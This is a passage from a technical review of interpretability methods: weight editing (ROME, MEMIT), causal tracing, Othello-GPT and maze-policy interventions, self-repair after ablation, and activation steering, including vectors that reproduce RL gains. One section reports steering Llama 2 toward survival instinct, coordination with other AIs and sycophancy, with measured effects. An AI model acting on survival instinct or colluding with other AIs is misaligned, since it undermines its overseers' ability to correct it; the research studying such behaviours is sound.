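### Weight editing in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly kept ROME's basic design. The best known, MEMIT, came from the same group and spreads the change over several layers so that it can insert many facts at once. Success rates on the standard benchmarks are close to perfect, but two papers from 2025 showed that the benchmarks were too easy.

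In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the usual tests feed the model the correct words of the answer as it generates, then cut its output off at the length of the correct answer. A model that gets the first word wrong, or adds nonsense after the last one, can still score well. The researchers edited models to correct answers they had got wrong, then let the models answer freely. Across six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Two methods that do not follow ROME's design lowered the average a lot. A corrected version of ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

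Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether an edit changes what the model treats as true. Suppose an edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not do so when the prompt ends in "is not". In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's edits produced the new answer 98.2% of the time after the positive prompt and 69.4% after the negated one. This suggests that the edit mainly ties the name to the word. Liu and colleagues describe all nine methods they tested as collapsing on all four datasets, but their results are more mixed. On one dataset, MEMIT's edits produced the new answer 77.5% of the time after the positive prompt and 6.2% after the negated one.

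The second test is more convincing because language models have trouble with negation even without edits. In it, edited models had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. On the CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time after a MEMIT edit, but judged the statement correctly only 37.3% of the time.

Some edits also damage the whole model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that a single ROME edit can wreck a model if the subject is one token at the start of the prompt. In that case, the denominator in ROME's formula and the size of the weight change were both about a thousand times outside their normal range. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that after 25 ROME edits in a row, GPT-2 XL had lost all the edited facts, along with its answers about unrelated facts. The 6-billion-parameter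 GPT-J collapsed in the same way. MEMIT did not damage GPT-J like this in the same test, so the instability comes from ROME rather than from weight editing in general.

Editing methods fail in new ways on newer kinds of model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Edits with one-token answers worked about as well as in ordinary models, but longer answers often failed because the method had optimised the edit only for the state before any blanks were filled. Including partly filled states in the optimisation fixed much of this. *CRANE* (2026) describes a dilemma in editing models that write out their reasoning about images. Fine-tuning and LoRA change the weights enough for an edit to generalise, but they also destroy the format of the model's reasoning, while lighter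 methods do not generalise.

Weight editing is therefore good at changing what a model outputs after a particular prompt, but much worse at changing what it treats as true. This makes a successful ROME edit weaker evidence of where the model stores the fact.

### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results agree when averaged across facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether they also agree for individual facts. If the model stores one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, an edit to each fact should work best at the layer that stores it.

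They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing on the MLP blocks, and separately edited the fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

(new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

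Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%. Edits at that layer worked very slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero.

In regressions across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

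The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance mostly because the last layer differed from the rest. ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer tested, which left little variation among those layers for tracing to explain. Success on rephrased prompts depended less on the layer, which explained 27.9% of the variance, but even there tracing added only 2.4 points. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise. It held too for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect tracing to help.

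### How both methods can work and still disagree

The residual stream is a sum, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what other layers have written. Suppose only layers 5 to 7 add to the score for "Seattle", each by 1. Tracing will identify those layers. An edit that makes layer 15 add 5 to the score for "Paris" will still change the answer, although layer 15 held nothing about the Space Needle. An edit at layer 3 can do the same if later layers pass it on. ROME finds v\* by searching for an output at the chosen layer that makes the new answer probable, so it can succeed at many layers.

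Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream, but they leave open why it seems to matter so little here. One possible explanation is the subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated, in which an edit works through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

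On this account, tracing finds where the model carries information about the subject on a given prompt, while editing finds where a change can override that information. Many researchers had confirmed their localisation results by editing the part they had identified and watching the behaviour change. That check is weak unless they also show that the same edit fails in other parts of the model.

Hase and colleagues considered another explanation, that inserting a false fact is the wrong task to compare with tracing. Knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing or strengthening it. They tried four variants of the task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. For each task, the table gives the method where tracing helped most.

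| Task | Goal of the edit | Method | Variance explained by layer | With tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Make a false answer probable | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer improbable | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
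| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more probable | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is noisy | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the set-up of tracing almost exactly and has little practical use, and even there it added only about three points. For erasure, tracing gave almost no help in choosing the layer in these experiments. The erasure result matters more for safety, because one might hope to remove dangerous knowledge by finding where it is stored in the model.

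Hase and colleagues tested short English prompts on two models that are small by current standards, but later work mostly supports their findings. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models and found that one fixed layer per model and dataset usually works nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. In their hardest case, a set of biographies, the success rate in GPT-2 XL was 89.0% with the best layer for each fact, 82.6% with the best fixed layer and 68.9% with layers chosen by causal tracing. Park and Jo found that causal tracing identifies the same site in diffusion models as in ordinary ones, but that this site only partly overlaps with the layers where edits work best, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them.

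There is little evidence that tracing shows where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. But it compares average results for a handful of configurations, much as Meng and colleagues did, so it does not show that tracing works for individual facts. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for editing the last three layers. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect in each model.

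### Overwriting a board and a goal

With facts, nobody knows in advance what the activation for "Space Needle" should contain. This problem doesn't arise with two small models, because the world they deal with is simple enough to describe completely.

Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in the board game Othello from only a list of the previous moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". It was given neither the rules nor a view of the board. After it was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. It could in principle have achieved this with rules of thumb about move sequences, without keeping track of the board.

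A small nonlinear probe could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations with an error of about 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers overwrote it for a chosen square. They adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc there as the other colour, then let the model continue. They had to repeat the change at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise restored the old board from the move list.

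They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors when the altered board could arise in play, compared with 2.68 without the change to the activations. For boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model cannot have memorised the right moves for impossible boards, so its predictions must depend on something like the board itself.

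This is stronger evidence than a patch that changes one word, because flipping one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, often in different parts of the board, and the altered model got nearly all of these changes right. Gradient descent could have found an unnatural pathway to the output, as can happen with learned directions, but an arbitrary push on the output would be unlikely to produce so many correct changes.

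Linear probes did much worse at first, which seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained with the wrong labels. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and a linear probe trained to predict a disc's owner works very well. Adding a vector to the model's activations was then enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board.

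The second model moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner both worked. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze, and looked for the part that represents the cheese. Each layer of this convolutional network consists of channels, which are grids of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. In one layer halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels were active where the cheese was. When the researchers wrote a high value into these channels at another location, the mouse tended to go there instead. Changing a single number in one channel was sometimes enough to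 redirect the mouse.

The control was only partial. It worked better for some locations than for others, and the network still tended to head for the top-right corner, because the edited channels carry only the position of the cheese. The experiment therefore locates the network's cheese goal but not its corner goal. It also shows that several channels carry the cheese's position redundantly, so changing one leaves the others encoding the real position.

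### Self-repair after deletion

Redundancy causes more trouble when researchers delete parts, because the rest of a network can react to the deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance on factual prompts in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, calculated by passing the layer's output straight through the unembedding. The second was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

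One would expect the second number to be at least as large, since deleting a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. When they deleted an important attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. With made-up numbers, the pattern looks like this:

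| Source of the logit | Intact model | After deleting layer 18's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 18 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 20 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Late MLP blocks | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Layer 18 contributed 3.0 to the logit, but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.5. A researcher who looked only at this fall would conclude that the layer hardly matters. The repair was also incomplete in the real model, where deletion still lowered the logit on average.

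It isn't obvious why a model should be able to compensate for deleted components. Some networks learn to do this because their training switches parts off at random, a technique called dropout, but this model was trained without it. Normalisation offers a partial explanation, since deleting a large component makes the stream shorter, and rescaling then enlarges everything else. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on a circuit whose backup heads earlier researchers had identified. With normalisation frozen at its original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their extra contribution. Deleting random sets of three heads that did similar damage did not bring out the same backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the deletion does.

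Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal along a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

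E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. For 52 of the 68 components, γ was negative, so they opposed the core neurons in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Removing the core signal also removes their opposition to it, which looks like repair. Layer 20 in the table above would fit the formula with own = 2 and γ = −1.5. The same formula then gives a contribution of 0.5 at λ = 1 and 2 at λ = 0.

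Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, which would not happen if the components stayed idle until some threshold. The researchers also tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing the right name. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The results are convincing for these two tasks. But the 81 components all had weights that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about a model as a whole.

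Their scale also shows a problem with the usual ways of deleting a neuron. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Replacing the value with 2, the halfway point, removes the signal. Setting it to zero puts the neuron at λ = −2, well past its value for the false statement. This pushes the model towards the wrong verdict, and every counterweight responds. Deleting the same neuron with zero or with an average can therefore give quite different results.

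If components that counteract the effects of others are common, they affect causal tracing too. Restoring a clean activation also triggers the components that counteract it, so the recovered probability understates the activation's contribution.

Researchers can measure a component's direct contribution as well as the effect of deleting it, and treat a large gap between the two as a sign of repair. They can also delete the main components first and then see which others become important, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does to find backup heads. Replacing an activation with several values instead of one shows whether the rest of the network responds in proportion. These methods all take more runs than a single deletion, and testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three.

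## Adding a vector while the model runs

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by α, to an activation h, giving h′ = h + αv. Most of the work is in finding a v that produces the intended behaviour, then choosing where to add it and how strongly.

### Building a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors for seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes that developers want to make). Many later studies use some version of this method.

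It starts from questions with two possible answers. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researcher makes two copies, and ends one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the other letter. The model then processes both, and the researcher saves the residual stream at the answer letter in layer L. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

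v = (1/N) Σ [h_L(question, answer with the behaviour) − h_L(question, answer without it)]

Averaging removes differences unrelated to the behaviour, such as the letter of the answer. Suppose the behaviour adds (0.5, 1) to the activation, and "A" instead of "B" adds (2, 0). If A is the answer with the behaviour in one question, the difference is (2.5, 1). If B is the answer with the behaviour in the next, the difference is (−1.5, 1). The average is (0.5, 1), which is exactly what the behaviour adds. The first pair alone would have given a vector that mostly represented the letter A, and so would a thousand pairs in which A is always the answer with the behaviour.

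Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by testing every one on 50 new questions. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter one. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked at other layers, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then. The effect may also weaken because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed size changes it proportionally less in later layers.

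They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so it didn't affect how the model processed the prompt. They used moderate multiples of the vector because larger ones made the text worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers.

They scored the results in two ways. On multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For free text, GPT-4 rated how much of the behaviour each response contained, on a ten-point scale. The free-text test is harder to pass, because the multiple-choice questions have the same format as those that produced the vector. The multiple-choice results for six of the behaviours in the larger model were:

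| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | System prompt only | System prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
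| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The system prompt here instructs the model to show the behaviour. For five of the six behaviours, combining the vector with this instruction had a larger effect than using either alone. The exception was sycophancy, where adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the score.

Fine-tuning the smaller model on the same questions often changed its free-text answers more than steering did. For survival instinct, the rating GPT-4 gave these answers rose from 4.75 to 8.86 after fine-tuning and to 5.66 with the vector. But fine-tuning the model to be sycophantic lowered its free-text sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 0.00, while the vector raised it to 1.26. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned something about multiple-choice questions that didn't carry over to free text.

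Panickssery and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, cut down to two options per question. The unsteered model assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding or subtracting a vector gave averages between 0.57 and 0.65, which they describe as no significant effect. But guessing scores 0.50, so the drop to 0.57, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

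### Topic, tone and truthfulness

A few months earlier, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) had shown that one pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens. It subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a strength c, and adds the result to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

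In GPT-2 XL, adding a vector for weddings made over 90% of completions mention weddings, compared with about 2% normally. Adding it at layer 6 of 48 worked best, which is proportionally much earlier than the best layers in Llama 2. The test is easy to pass because it only counts wedding words, which can appear in text that makes no sense.

Their tests on film reviews also measured fluency, using another language model's perplexity, which is higher when the text is more surprising. The aim was to continue a negative review in a positive tone. Steering raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 41.7% to 66.9%, but also raised perplexity from 6.1 to 15.2. When the aim was to make the same model less toxic, steering hardly changed either perplexity (6.3 to 6.7) or toxicity (0.114 to 0.108).

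Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models more truthful by steering individual attention heads instead of the whole stream. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and they kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these they computed a difference in means θ, scaled to length 1, and changed the head's activation x to

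x′ = x + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α was 15. A shift of fifteen standard deviations is far larger than ordinary text would produce, though it changed only 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, another such version. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Increasing α further made the models decline to comment more often.

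With vectors computed from only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, the original LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%. The intervention also helped slightly on other tests, so its effect was not limited to TruthfulQA. On a set of real Google queries, for example, it raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3%.

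Li and colleagues also compared steering directions in LLaMA-7B, each at the strength that worked best for it. The difference in means scored 42.3%, the probe's direction 34.8% and a random direction 31.2%, compared with 30.5% without steering. The probe's direction distinguished true answers from false ones well but worked poorly for steering, so in practice a direction can support the reading claim of the linear representation hypothesis while giving little support to the writing claim.

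### Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature

To compute a difference in means, researchers must first name a behaviour and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a large catalogue of directions that researchers then try to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

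The autoencoder first computes how active each feature is for a given activation x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of the features' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training chooses all the e's, d's and b's to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of its features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. All three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but their features did not describe a sizeable part of the stream.

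To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. For one feature, almost all of these mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responded to transit infrastructure, including tunnels, ferries and even wormholes.

To steer with feature i, Templeton and colleagues clamp its activity to a value c and rebuild the activation from the features. They also add back the reconstruction error x − x̂, so that the part the autoencoder missed isn't lost. Everything else cancels, which leaves

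x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Suppose the feature's highest value on the training data was 4 and the researcher clamps it to five times that, 20. This adds 20dᵢ on a token where the feature is inactive and 17dᵢ on a token where its activity is already 3. Since most features are inactive on most tokens, clamping one to a high value is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector.

According to an appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, getting interesting effects usually required setting a feature to a value outside the range it takes on real text. The suggested reason is that a concept normally activates several related features together, so a feature changed alone has to make up for the rest. At around 100 times the feature's maximum on real text, the model breaks down and may repeat one token forever.

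Researchers also use steering to check the labels they give features. If turning up a feature labelled "transit" makes the model write about transit, the label looks right. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical analysis of the method, points out how heavily this check relies on steering. The check is reliable only to the extent that steering a feature has effects specific to that feature.

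Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU held up reasonably well for all 29. Outside that range it fell sharply. Anthropic therefore looked for side effects within the range:

| Feature turned up | Intended or expected effect | Side effect |
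|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion views | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Multiple perspectives | Age bias down 17%, disability bias down 7% | Little or no loss of accuracy |

The feature for immigration itself changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic picked the features by the texts that activate them, and later layers may not respond to a feature in the way its label suggests. Some of the spillover may also reflect real structure in the model, since people who oppose abortion often have views on immigration too. In a small comparison, changing the prompt instead had similar side effects, so the problem may not be specific to features.

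Strong steering can also do damage that has little to do with what the feature means. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, found that clamping a feature lowered scores on factual recall and reasoning, and that steering an unrelated feature caused similar losses. A fair test of side effects therefore needs an unrelated feature as a control.

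*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures whether steering with a feature pushes the model in a consistent direction across contexts, and how much it disturbs other features. Statistics of the feature that take little compute predicted both before any steering took place. But the statistics that worked differed between models and between autoencoders, so there is no general rule yet for picking features that steer consistently and with few side effects.

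### Vectors learned by gradient descent

A third way to get a vector is to train it. The researcher freezes all the weights, treats v as the only thing that can change, and defines a loss, such as −log of the probability of some desired text. If v is added at positions 1 to T, each training step is

v′ = v − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at position t. This takes more computation than a difference in means, because the gradients have to travel back through the model. In return, the vector is optimised for its effect on the output, and it doesn't have to resemble anything the model computes on its own.

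*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recounts how work on adding vectors began. In 2019, Subramani and colleagues worked with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward. They searched for a vector that, when added to the hidden state at every step, would make a frozen model write a particular sentence. In their largest model, they recovered at least 99% of the tokens.

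They then tried the same thing with random strings of tokens, and the vectors could store up to 28 of those almost perfectly. A trained vector can evidently hold a lot of information that was never in the model, so if such a vector makes a model recite a sentence, that is only weak evidence that the model already "had" the sentence.

A 2022 paper on GPT-2 introduced the term "steering vector", which originally meant a vector that makes a model produce one exact text. In the smallest GPT-2, adding a vector once, at the first position in layer 6, recovered sentences with a score of 99.8 out of 100. Adding a vector at every position just before the output scored only 6.7. A fixed vector added just before the output changes the model's score for each word by the same amount at every position, so it can make certain words more likely but can't control their order. When the vector is added at a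 lower layer, later layers can transform it differently at each position.

Subramani and colleagues also subtracted the average vector for negative sentences from the average for positive ones. Adding 1.5 times the difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". Moving in the opposite direction turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is bitter and bitter".

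### How much of reinforcement learning fits in a vector

Developers often improve a trained model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can change billions of weights. Two studies from 2026 tested how much of the improvement survives if one throws away the weight changes and adds fixed vectors to the original model instead. They measure this as the share of the gain recovered:

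(score with vectors − original score) / (score after RL − original score)

If RL raises a score from 40 to 60 and the vectors reach 57, the share is 17/20, or 85%.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied five language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They trained a copy of each model with RL, froze the original, and trained one vector per chosen layer to make the original imitate the copy. They added the same vectors at every token of every prompt. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from RL.

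It worked only when the copy behaved much like the original, as it does after RL. When the vectors were used to imitate models trained in other ways, performance dropped a lot and sometimes collapsed. LoRA worked better when the copy and the original differed a lot, and full training worked better still.

The vectors also had to go into the lower or middle layers. Near the output they stopped improving early, although their gradients were about as large as in the lower layers. Cai and colleagues suspected that too few layers remained to turn a constant push into one that suits the context. To test this, they let the strength of the vector depend on the token:

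h′ = h + b·s(a·h)

Here a and b are trained vectors, and s is a nonlinear function that turns a·h into a single number, which sets the strength. The direction b stays the same everywhere. Letting the strength vary with the input improved the results at all four late layers tested. A version with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not, so the improvement came at least partly from the dependence on the input.

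The vectors were not unique either. They trained one set of vectors on science questions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then a second set at right angles to the first, a third at right angles to both, and so on. The first set scored 67.5% on its own and the eighth scored 62.0%. This is the non-identifiability that Venkatesh and Kurapath argued for, in a setting where the vectors clearly have an effect.

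The vectors that reproduced RL lay almost entirely in directions where activations barely vary. Only 1 to 2% of their squared length fell within the 10% of dimensions where activations vary most, compared with the 10% expected of a random vector. Forcing the vectors into those high-variance dimensions did not recover the gain. Later layers evidently respond to some directions in which ordinary text produces little variation. This counts against part of Venkatesh and Kurapath's earlier argument, which treated such directions as candidates for ones that later layers ignore.

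*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for image and video generators. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, which describes how the noisy image should change. RL can make such a model better at writing requested words in an image or at including every object the prompt mentions. Since words and objects differ from prompt to prompt, one would expect these improvements to require changes that depend on the prompt.

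They added vectors to the output of each block of the frozen original model and trained these vectors, without using the reward, so that the model's velocities matched those of the RL-tuned version. The vectors could differ between early and late steps, but not between prompts, positions in the image or random seeds. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the vectors contained about 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA adapter trained with RL. The table also shows how much of the gain they recovered by simply adding the average difference between the two models' activations.

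| Model | Reward | Average difference | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, no penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
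| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video), all weights tuned | Rule-based tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The video results come from two models because the other four examined showed no clear gain from RL. A share can exceed 100% because the vectors were trained to match velocities, and small mismatches can happen to raise the reward.

They also ran RL on SD3.5-M, training only the vectors. This achieved 104.6% of the gain from ordinary RL on legible text and 103.6% on human preference. In blind comparisons, 25 people preferred the steered images to those from the original model 60 to 65% of the time, and were evenly split between steered and RL-tuned images.

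A constant vector can have different effects on different prompts because of attention. Suppose a position in the image gives a share m of its attention to the text of the prompt. If steering shifts all the text's keys (the vectors that attention compares against) by the same δ, the new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × e^(q·δ/√d)

where q is the image position's own query vector and d is its length in numbers. Take two positions that both start at m = 0.5. If q·δ/√d is 1 for one of them and −1 for the other, their shares become 0.73 and 0.27. The same shift makes one position read more from the prompt and the other read less.

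This route matters in the real model. When Meral and colleagues let image positions read only the unsteered version of the text, the vectors kept 20.5% of their gain for legible text and 10.5% for human preference. With the same change, the RL-tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of their gains, so RL seems to work largely through the same route.

### What this says about trained behaviour

For these models and rewards, most of what RL added is compact. The vectors are unlikely to store much new knowledge, as Subramani's could with random tokens, because they stay the same while the words the model must produce change with every prompt. The ability to produce those words must already be in the frozen network. Turner and colleagues doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill. If they were right, most of this RL didn't teach one either, and mainly made the model use abilities it already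 had.

Adding a vector works less well for teaching a model something new. Meral and colleagues also looked at image models given ordinary fine-tuning on example pictures to draw six fictional people. Vectors recovered only 68 to 83% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters did better. This fits the trouble Cai and colleagues had imitating models trained in other ways.

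The title of Meral and colleagues' paper still goes further than the evidence. Adding a constant vector is enough to produce most of the gain, but RL itself changed the weights, and its effect on the activations varied with the input. For legible text, the average of that effect recovered only 21.5% of the gain, while the trained vectors kept 96% of their gain after the researchers removed their component along that average. The trained vectors therefore change the activations differently from RL but produce nearly the same result. Neither study tested RL for long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Cai and colleagues used only tasks with checkable answers.

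### A rank-1 adapter is a vector with a variable weight

The smallest possible LoRA adapter sits between a steering vector and ordinary fine-tuning. It has rank 1, which means that its change to a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row, ΔW = baᵀ. The output of the layer becomes

(W + baᵀ)h = Wh + (a·h)b

Like steering, the adapter adds a fixed vector b, but it multiplies b by a weight, a·h, that depends on the input activation h. With a = (1, −1) and b = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 1) gives a weight of 2, so the adapter adds (1.2, 1.6). For (1, 2) the weight is −1, so it subtracts b. For (2, 2) the weight is 0, so it adds nothing. An adapter of rank 8 adds eight such vectors, each with its own weight.

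If a·h is about the same for every input, a fixed steering vector could replace the adapter with little loss. If a·h is large for medical questions and near zero for everything else, the adapter can change the model's medical advice without changing its advice about cars. A fixed vector added at the same place can do this only if later layers respond to it differently for the two kinds of question.

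## How reliably steering works across models and tasks

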